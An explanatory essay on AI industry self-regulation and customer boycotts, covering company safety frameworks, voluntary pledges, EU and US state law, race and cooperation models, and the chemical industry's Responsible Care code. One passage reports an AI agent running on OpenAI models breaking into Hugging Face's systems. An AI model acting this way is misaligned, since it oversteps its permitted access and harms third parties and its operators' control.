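# Can AI companies be relied on to regulate their own safety, and what can customers change by what they buy?

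## What self-regulation and buyer pressure mean in the AI industry

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have written most of the safety rules they work under. They decide which dangerous abilities to test for and how much risk is acceptable, and they usually judge for themselves whether a new model passes. The European Union and several American states have begun to add legal duties, though many of those duties rely on documents the companies drafted.

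This arrangement raises the questions of whether the public can trust companies to restrain themselves, and whether customers can, by cancelling, switching or refusing to buy, correct a company that fails to. The questions are linked because when a company does not restrain itself and the law requires little of it, its customers are among the few outsiders who can influence it. Courts and journalists can too, but they mostly act after something has gone wrong, while customers can leave at any time.

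### A scale of arrangements

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, checks and enforces its own rules of conduct without being legally required to. Few real arrangements fit this definition fully. They range from one company's private policy to rules that a regulator enforces, and they differ in who writes the rules, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks them.

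The most private form of self-regulation is a company's own policy. In AI this is usually a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google its Frontier Safety Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. These policies can be quite exact. Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes a rule xAI adopted in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. But xAI chose both the test and the threshold, and could change either.

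A joint industry code is a set of rules that competitors agree on. Its advantage over a policy that one company adopts alone is that a company can follow it without falling behind, provided its rivals follow it too. The closest recent example in AI is the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, although a charity published them and a king convened the talks.

Codes with a government behind them are further along, and they include most of the well-known AI pledges. These pledges are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. A company that deceives its customers may still face a case under ordinary consumer law. Six companies signed one such commitment at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in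 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and companies that don't sign must show it some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*; Meta did not.

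At the far end, a regulator enforces the rules. The EU reached this point on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets these requests as the end of a cooperative grace period. The office has few staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38.

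American state laws are harder to classify. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they leave the content to the developer, so a company could comply by writing an undemanding framework and keeping to it. California's maximum penalty is also modest, at $1 million per violation according to Gallagher. The European ceiling of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

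In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that follows the California and New York model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Its main addition is a yearly check of each developer's safety practices by an auditor independent of the developer (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

A frontier developer in December 2026 therefore faces different degrees of regulation from different governments. It answers to a regulator in the European Union, while California holds it to rules it wrote itself. At the US federal level it answers to almost nobody, because Congress has passed no frontier AI law and the administration does not want one. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president has openly preferred working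 with AI companies to regulating them.

AI companies disagree about how far they should regulate themselves. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the policy statements of five of them. Anthropic asks for a new agency that could block the release of a model posing a significant risk of catastrophe, and Microsoft's 2023 blueprint proposes licences. Google wants an industry-funded body supervised by the government, with developers certifying their own models before a major release. OpenAI would strengthen the government's existing testing centre but does not say whether the centre could halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release.

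### From the 2023 commitments to the Dumfries House Principles

The main joint pledges and policies came in this order:

- In July 2023 seven AI companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments, including a promise to test models before release.
- In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, more than a dozen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds.
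- During 2025, 12 frontier companies published or updated a safety framework, a count that Gallagher takes from the International AI Safety Report 2026.
- On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which centres on internal controls and independent audits.
- On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions among leaders, published the Dumfries House Principles at a Buckingham Palace reception.

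The Dumfries House Principles are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III gathered AI leaders in September 2026. Confidential talks followed, and Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, along with people from government, universities and charities. Under the ten principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans must always control it because the "stakes are ultimate", as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Developers must also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". Other principles cover the environment, work and education, and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens.

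It is uncertain how far any company has bound itself. The foundation calls the companies contributors and says that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling them signatories, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Even if they are, their wording would make them difficult to enforce. Anyone who has a model's MASK score can compare it with xAI's limit of 50 percent, but no comparable measurement shows when a developer stops being "transparent by design". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers would have to settle who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and how to test and monitor it. Without that work, the principles are little more than a statement of aims that critics can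 cite against a company.

### What "safety" covers, and who bears the harm

In the AI industry, safety covers harm to users, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, and harm to third parties. It also covers misuse, when a person uses a model for fraud, hacking or weapons, and loss of control, when a system acts against the intentions of the people running it. These categories overlap because misuse and loss of control can each harm users or third parties.

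An incident in July 2026 shows the overlap. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. OpenAI called the event unprecedented, and experts said it showed the risks of losing control of AI and of models being used for cyberattacks, according to Soares.

Economists call this external harm, meaning harm to people who neither sell nor buy the product. A product can therefore be safe for its buyer and dangerous to others. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X and its AI tool, Grok. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that doctored sexual images had been circulating on the network, some of which may have shown the abuse of children. A user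 who asks for such an image and gets it has no complaint about the product, but the person pictured does, and may never have used Grok.

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made the same point about frontier developers in general after the September accord. In remarks that Duball quotes, Pascal described companies in a race "whose costs are borne by the American people", and called for legal liability and regulation. Harm to outsiders is also hard to correct through customer pressure. Customers have a selfish reason to drop a product that hurts them, but if it works well and hurts somebody else, they have to give up something useful for the sake of strangers.

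### Who pays, and the ways of not paying

Several groups put money into AI companies. Subscribers pay a monthly fee for a chatbot. Businesses pay for staff accounts or build the models into their own software, and governments do much the same under procurement rules. Advertisers pay to reach people who use free versions, so even a non-paying user can cost a company money by leaving. Investors finance the training of new models in the hope of later returns, and their influence may weaken safety. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024, in a passage Gallagher summarises, that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that impede returns.

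People can withhold money from an AI company by cancelling, switching to a rival or never buying. Cancelling ends an existing payment, so the loss appears in the company's accounts. Switching does the same but also gives the money to a rival, which helps only if the rival is more careful. Never buying is the hardest to notice, because no payment stops and the company cannot easily tell people who refuse on principle from people who have no use for a chatbot.

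A boycott is an organised refusal to buy from a company or use its products, meant to change its conduct. A subscriber who cancels over the price is therefore not boycotting. If a thousand subscribers leave over safety but tell nobody, the company can hardly tell them apart from a thousand who left over the price. In a boycott, customers give a reason and make a demand, so managers know what they would have to change to win them back.

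### The case for self-regulation and the case against

Defenders of self-regulation argue that the engineers who trained a model know its abilities and faults better than any civil servant. Even Gallagher, who thinks the present arrangement is failing, accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace. Recent events support the concern about speed. Help Net Security reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and in Washington the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has described the proposals of the House's own AI task force as "rendered obsolete", partly by technical progress. A company can revise its testing policy far faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The commentator Dean Ball considers it a strength of California's law that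 it prescribes no technical standards, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards would be best. These are good reasons to let developers help design the tests, but weaker reasons to let them judge the results, since an outside auditor with enough access could run the same tests.

Critics answer that expertise does not remove a conflict of interest. The company that profits from releasing a model also defines "safe enough" and decides whether the model has met that standard. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but few outsiders can check. Voluntary commitments also set no penalty for breaking them. The White House has given companies deadlines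 for the first steps under the September accord, but LaCasse notes that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that slows down alone falls behind. Anthropic has dropped its pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it could not keep the risks below a stated level. In discussing that decision, Gallagher recounts that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". His reasoning depends on the market rewarding whoever moves fastest. If enough customers bought from the more careful developer, competition would favour restraint instead.

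## Economic theory: when companies restrain themselves and when buyers can make them

### Why a company might pay for safety

A company that cares only about profit still has reasons to make its products safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the main ones in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while working at OpenAI. Buyers who can see that a product is dangerous avoid it or pay less for it. A company that hopes to sell to the same people for years loses future sales when its reputation suffers, and the people it injures can sue. A developer with a reputation for recklessness may also find it harder to hire, because technology workers have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build.

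An accident at one company can also hurt its competitors. Customers and legislators who cannot tell developers apart may treat the accident as evidence about all of them, and a law passed in response will apply to careful developers as well as careless ones. Each company has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be safe. This shared reputation gives it a weaker reason to be safe itself, because it bears only part of the damage that its own accident would do to the industry's reputation.

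Companies may also restrain themselves to keep stricter law away. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) note that people who want a law have to organise and pay for a campaign. Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and winning it would cost $30 million. Once the industry voluntarily provides a little over $70 million of that benefit, campaigning for the rest would cost more than it could gain. Evidence on toxic chemicals supports the theory. Using the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases as the threat grew.

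In this theory, companies do restrain themselves, but less than the law would require, and how much depends on how serious the threat of a law is. If campaigning for the law would cost its supporters more than the law is worth to them, the company doesn't need to offer anything. AI developers therefore have less reason to pre-empt a federal frontier AI law, which the administration does not want, than a state law that a legislature is ready to pass.

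The public may also settle for less than this calculation implies. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking tougher regulation, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. If people react the same way to AI pledges, a weak pledge from all the leading developers could do more to hold off a law than a strong pledge from one.

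### Why it may pay too little

These incentives work well only when demanding conditions are met. Buyers and the company must both know how safe the product is, and the harm must fall on somebody who can make the company pay for it.

External harm violates the last condition. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and would prevent $4 million of expected harm to customers and $30 million of expected harm to outsiders. The test is worth running, since it prevents $34 million of expected harm. But customers will pay at most $4 million extra for the safer product, so a company that owes the outsiders nothing loses at least $6 million by running it.

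Liability law could close this gap by making the company pay for the other $30 million, but Askell and colleagues doubt that it will do so fully for AI. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse for a court to attribute to one developer. Others may be larger than the company can pay for. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

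Pressure to move quickly adds to the problem, because testing takes time and a developer that reaches the market first may win scarce computing hardware, researchers, and customers who find it troublesome to switch later. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first is sometimes small, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies have much less reason to race without that advantage.

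### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the worry about speed into a small mathematical model. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

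A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much ability matters. When µ is large, differences in ability outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

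- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting more equals the loss. This happens at s = µ/(en), where the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, teams choose full safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by taking a risk.

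If each team knows its own ability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every team's ability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, which keeps it just fast enough that trying to overtake it isn't worth the risk for the second team.

With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

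| | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety. Cutting corners therefore only makes the winner's AI more likely to fail.

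Adding teams raises the risk in every column of the table, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

More surprisingly, risk is lowest in every case when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Today's developers are nearer to the right-hand column, since they publish their models' scores on common tests. This doesn't justify secrecy about safety, because the harm in the model comes from knowledge of ability, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

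The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and should not be read as forecasts. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, in a race that ends with one winner, and there are no customers or laws. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race in which companies compete to stay ahead. Rivals who meet repeatedly can reward or punish each other, which the model does not allow.

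### Two companies that would both prefer caution

A smaller example shows how companies can all want caution and still not choose it. Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to test a new model fully or to rush it out. The table gives their profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, Alder's first:

| | Birch is cautious | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is cautious** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
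| **Alder rushes** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Birch is careful, Alder earns 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If Birch rushes, Alder earns 3 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Alder therefore rushes whatever it expects Birch to do, and Birch reasons the same way. Each ends up with 3, when both would have earned 6 by being careful.

Askell and colleagues reply that nothing fixes these numbers for good. Let p be the probability, in Alder's eyes, that Birch will be cautious. Caution pays for Alder if

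6p + 1(1 − p) > 8p + 3(1 − p).

No value of p satisfies this, so trust alone cannot help the two companies. But suppose that a company which rushes while its rival is careful gets bad publicity, which lowers its payoff by 3, from 8 to 5. Caution is then the better choice when p is above two-thirds, so each company will be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be.

In their general account, five changes make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a value in the example. Companies can trust each other more, which raises p. Mutual caution can become more profitable (the 6), and being the only careful company can become less damaging (the 1). Rushing ahead of a careful rival can become less profitable (the 8), and so can a race in which every company rushes (the 3). To bring these changes about, Askell and colleagues propose correcting companies' mistaken beliefs about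 each other, joint research on safety, more outside oversight of development, and rewards for companies that keep to standards. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make unsafe products expensive for drug companies.

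The two-thirds is the weak point in this reply. Alder needs some basis for its confidence, and Askell and colleagues admit that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. When Anthropic's chief scientist defended the end of its pause pledge by pointing to competitors who were racing ahead, he was in effect saying that p was low.

Customers could also change the payoffs in the table. Suppose that business worth 3 moves from a company that rushes to a rival that does not. The payoff of 8 falls to 5 and the payoff of 1 rises to 4, so caution becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. In this example, any transfer above 2 is enough. But customers can only move their business this way if they know which company is careful.

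### What buyers cannot see

Buyers cannot judge the safety of an AI product even after using it. Economists call products with such qualities credence goods. A subscriber finds out within days whether a chatbot writes good code, but cannot learn from using it whether the developer skipped a test or whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect.

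Buyers learn very little about the risk of rare disasters by waiting to see which products cause accidents. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 97 percent chance of a clean record after three years, and a model a hundred times safer has a 99.97 percent chance, so the two will nearly always look equally safe. If the first accident is irreversible, buyers will also learn of the danger too late to prevent the harm.

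When buyers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, they will not pay more for care, so a company that spends on safety bears the cost without being able to charge more. Better marketing does not solve this, because a careless company can make the same claims. Someone buyers trust, such as an outside auditor, a regulator or a campaign group with technical staff, has to check those claims. Even they may struggle, because the developers themselves only partly understand how their models work. A company can sincerely overrate its own product and therefore spend too little on safety.

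### Why most individuals stay out of boycotts

Knowing which company is at fault gives a customer little reason to leave it. John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, identify two obstacles. The first is the free-rider problem, in which people who keep using the product benefit from a successful boycott as much as those who gave it up. The second is that each customer is too small to matter. Someone who pays $20 a month to a company with ten million such subscribers withholds one ten-millionth of its subscription income by leaving. A self-interested customer who did this sum would stay, especially when the harm falls on outsiders and even a successful boycott may bring the customer nothing.

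Some people still boycott, so they must have other motives. *Why we Boycott* tested several of them during a boycott of a multinational company that had closed factories. The wish to make a difference was one of the factors that predicted who joined. Consumers who thought the closures egregious were also more likely to take part, but only a minority of them did, so an organiser should expect far fewer people to boycott a company than to condemn it.

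### Choosing a target

Most boycotts have an organiser, who must decide which company to target. *A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition* (Innes, 2004 working paper; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2006) models an environmental group facing two companies of unequal size. Each company can use a clean or a dirty production method, and the clean one costs more per unit. The companies first decide whether to commit to the clean method. The group then picks a target and decides how much to spend on a boycott, which it can call off if the target gives in.

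The group's spending makes customers feel worse about buying from the target. Innes has in mind a social ethic like the one against crossing a picket line. He avoids the free-rider problem simply by assuming that a better-funded campaign creates a stronger sense of duty.

Innes finds that boycotts can happen even when the group and the companies know each other's circumstances, so that a company that would lose could give in beforehand. These boycotts come in two forms. The group may launch a large boycott against the bigger company, which has many customers to lose and soon gives in. Or it may run a small boycott against the smaller company. Because that company's dirty production is small, the group spends little on the boycott, and the company finds it cheaper to put up with it than to change its methods. The group keeps going because the boycott still moves some customers to the cleaner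 rival.

In this model, boycotting both companies equally achieves nothing, because every customer has to buy from one or the other and equal penalties cancel out. The assumption that customers never give up the product is false of many people who use a chatbot for amusement, but nearly true of a business that has built its software around an AI model. Such a business would have no supplier to switch to if a campaign asked it to leave every AI company at once, but it would have one if the campaign targeted a single company and named a safer rival.

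### How boycotts and regulators interact

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models the interaction between a company, an activist group and a regulator. It treats a boycott as a war of attrition, in which each side takes losses for as long as the boycott lasts and hopes the other will give up first. A boycott can change what the company does only if it costs the company more per day than the restraint the activists demand.

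In the equilibrium they concentrate on, with no regulator, their formulas have the odd result that a boycott lasts longer and is less likely to succeed when the activists care more about winning. The company gives in at a rate of r × e/b, where r is the rate at which both sides discount the future, e is what the boycott costs the activists, and b is what they gain if the company changes. If r is 10 percent a year, e is 3 and b is 1, the company gives in at a rate of 0.3 a year. If the activists give up at a rate of 0.1 a year, the boycott lasts two and a half years on average and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the activists care twice as much, so that b is 2, the average boycott lasts four years and the chance of success falls to 60 percent.

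The reason is that each side in this equilibrium is on the point of giving up. Activists who care a great deal will carry on even if the company is slow to concede, so the company can take longer. Egorov and Harstad trace the result to the activists' inability to commit to a long boycott at the start. In other equilibria, one side gives up at once. The result suggests that strong feeling is a poor substitute for a commitment the company can believe, such as a customer's two-year contract with a rival, but it does not mean that indifferent activists do best.

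Adding a regulator changes what a boycott does. Without one, the company restrains itself in order to prevent or end the boycott. With an active regulator, it restrains itself to avoid public regulation, and it does so at the same rate whether or not there is a boycott. The boycott instead makes the regulator more likely to step in. (The rate stays the same because Egorov and Harstad assume that the regulator does not care about the boycott itself.)

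The possibility of self-regulation also helps activists when there is no regulator, since it gives the company something to concede. When there is a regulator, it helps the company, because the regulator prefers a voluntary solution, which is cheaper to administer, and delays in the hope of getting one. If the model is a fair guide, customers who put pressure on an AI company in the United States should mainly aim to change the company's own rules. In Europe they may achieve more by giving the AI Office a reason to act, and they should be wary of new voluntary promises that delay it.

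Egorov and Harstad (2018), in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective*, argue that boycotts work best in highly competitive industries, where customers can easily find a substitute and companies with thin margins cannot afford to lose them. AI fits this description only in part, because chatbots are close substitutes but only a handful of companies sell frontier models. Haan (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Consumer Boycotts*, finds that the effect of competition is ambiguous and that the threat of boycotts can raise companies' expected profits, because each company gains more market power when its competitor is boycotted than it loses when it is boycotted itself. Customers who leave may therefore face a higher price for the alternative.

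### When a boycott bites

A simple calculation shows how large a boycott has to be. Let N be the number of paying customers and x the share who leave because of the boycott. Let m be the monthly margin on each customer, meaning what the customer pays minus what it costs to serve them, and let T be the number of months they stay away. R is the cost of other damage to the company's reputation, such as lost contracts or difficulty in hiring, and G is what the company gains from the disputed conduct. The boycott costs more than the conduct is worth if

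N × x × m × T + R > G.

An invented company, Cedar, has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $12 a month to serve, leaving a monthly margin of $8 per subscriber. Cedar considers releasing a model before its safety tests are complete, and expects to gain $60 million by reaching the market early. It estimates the wider damage to its reputation at $10 million. The early release therefore loses money only if Cedar also loses more than $50 million in subscriber margin.

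| Share who leave | Away for 3 months | Away for 12 months | Away for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.8 million | $19.2 million | $38.4 million |
| 5% | $12 million | $48 million | $96 million |
| 10% | $24 million | $96 million | $192 million |

If 2 percent of subscribers leave for three months, Cedar loses less than a tenth of the amount needed. If 5 percent leave for a year, the boycott narrowly fails. To succeed, it needs about 21 percent to leave for three months, 5.2 percent for a year or 2.6 percent for two years. The damage depends on the share who leave multiplied by how long they stay away, so a small group can do as much damage as a large one if it stays away long enough.

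The result depends on the margin. If a subscriber pays $20 a month but uses the service so heavily that serving them costs $25, Cedar saves money when they leave. High-margin business customers matter far out of proportion to their number. The relevant share is also net of any people who subscribe to support the company against its critics.

The gain matters even more. Suppose Cedar believes it is in a race and that coming first is worth $5 billion. If all 10 million subscribers left for a year, the lost margin would be $960 million, far too little to deter it. Customers therefore have the least influence when a company most wants to hurry, unless their leaving also scares off investors whose money the company needs to stay in the race.

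Timing also limits what a boycott can do. Once Cedar has released the model and earned the $60 million, customers cannot reverse the decision. They can influence it beforehand, if Cedar expects them to leave, or they can influence the next release. They have more influence over conduct that earns money every month, because the company can end its losses by stopping. Whether it stops then depends on how the monthly loss compares with the monthly gain, which is the condition in Egorov and Harstad's model.

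All of this assumes that Cedar can predict how many customers will leave and for how long, and that it bases its decision on that prediction. Managers who underestimate a boycott will go ahead even when an accurate forecast would have deterred them.

### Users who trust selectively

Customers can also refuse a product until somebody has checked it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which people copy whatever seems to be working for others instead of calculating the best choice. In the paper's model, users adopt an AI system or do without it, developers build it safely or cut corners, and regulators enforce the rules or neglect them.

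In the main numerical example, a safe system is worth 4 to the user, while an unsafe one is worth less and may harm the user. A developer earns 4 from a sale, saves 0.5 by building an unsafe system and loses 1.5 if a regulator punishes it. Regulators receive funding of 4 when users adopt the system, whether or not the regulators have done their job.

In one model, regulators get the same funding whether or not they do their work, so they always do better by neglecting it. Developers then have no punishment to fear and cut corners. Users adopt a system if even an unsafe one leaves them better off, and otherwise stay away. Heavier penalties make no difference because regulators don't impose them. Paying regulators a bonus for catching offenders helps for a while, but it can lead to a cycle in which enforcement makes developers comply, regulators find nobody to catch and stop looking, and unsafe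 development returns.

Users can break the cycle by adopting AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that neglects its work then loses its funding, so it has a reason to enforce the rules, and developers comply because the penalty of 1.5 exceeds the 0.5 they would save. When enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, this can lead to safe development and full trust. When it costs 5, the arrangement fails, as expected, since the regulator receives only 4. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are realistic for frontier AI because regulators compete with developers for the same experts and computing hardware. They recommend spending public money to build the government's capacity.

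In this model, users discipline the regulator, and the regulator disciplines the developer. Users need not understand AI, but they must know which regulators do their jobs. The model therefore offers little support for replacing regulation with customer pressure. Users in the model also cannot choose between competing AI systems, so it cannot show what happens when they switch to a safer one. It also leaves out third parties whom the system might harm.

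Two years later, *Trust or Check?* (2026) dropped the assumption that users either trust a system or avoid it. In its model, users and developers interact repeatedly, and trust means checking less often. Users who trust completely stop checking, and developers can then shift more and more risk onto them. Easier checking makes developers more trustworthy and helps users judge how much trust they deserve. An ordinary subscriber has no easy way to check a frontier model, but can easily read an outside auditor's published findings.

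## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear utilities, carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and stockbrokers have all policed themselves to some degree. Several have done so long enough for researchers to compare what companies promised with what happened. Most of these arrangements achieved less than their sponsors hoped, but American nuclear power is an important exception.

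### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, including ones for emergency planning and preventing pollution. It specified which procedures companies should have but not how far they should cut emissions, so a company could in principle meet the demand for less waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short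 during the 1990s.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

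Firms that polluted more than expected for their size and branch of industry were more likely to be members, and members did not clean up faster than other firms after the programme began. In the main comparison, they improved more slowly. That result is less secure because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The data provide no evidence that the programme helped, and the evidence that it did harm is inconclusive.

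Even so, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox considered it possible that Responsible Care drew attention to the firms outside it and pushed them to improve. They also noted that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully.

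A later study with more years of data found worse results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants up to 2001, using statistical methods designed to account for differences between firms that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, and firms that didn't. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so members' plants were nearly four years behind.

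Over the same years, however, membership appears to have reduced accidents, by between 0.7 and 3 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. The difference between accidents and emissions makes sense if companies were acting in their own interest, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

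From 2005, the American Chemistry Council required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. One likely reason is that auditors can only check a company against the standard they are given, and this one dealt mostly with procedures. By the council's own count, in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45 percent since 2017, but their emissions of hazardous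 air pollutants have risen by 2 percent, with more facilities reporting them.

The same problem could arise in AI, where Illinois law and the September 2026 White House accord both rely on independent audits. An audit may change very little if it confirms only that a developer followed its own undemanding framework.

### Why weak performers join

A code without sanctions can attract the companies that most need disciplining. In a hypothetical example, a major pollution lawsuit would cost either of two chemical companies $50 million. Each year, the dirty company has a 10 percent chance of facing one and the clean company has a 1 percent chance. Joining an industry code lets a company tell the court that it followed accepted practice, which cuts its expected loss by a fifth. Membership is therefore worth $1 million a year to the dirty company and $100,000 to the clean one. If it costs $300,000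 a year, only the dirty company joins.

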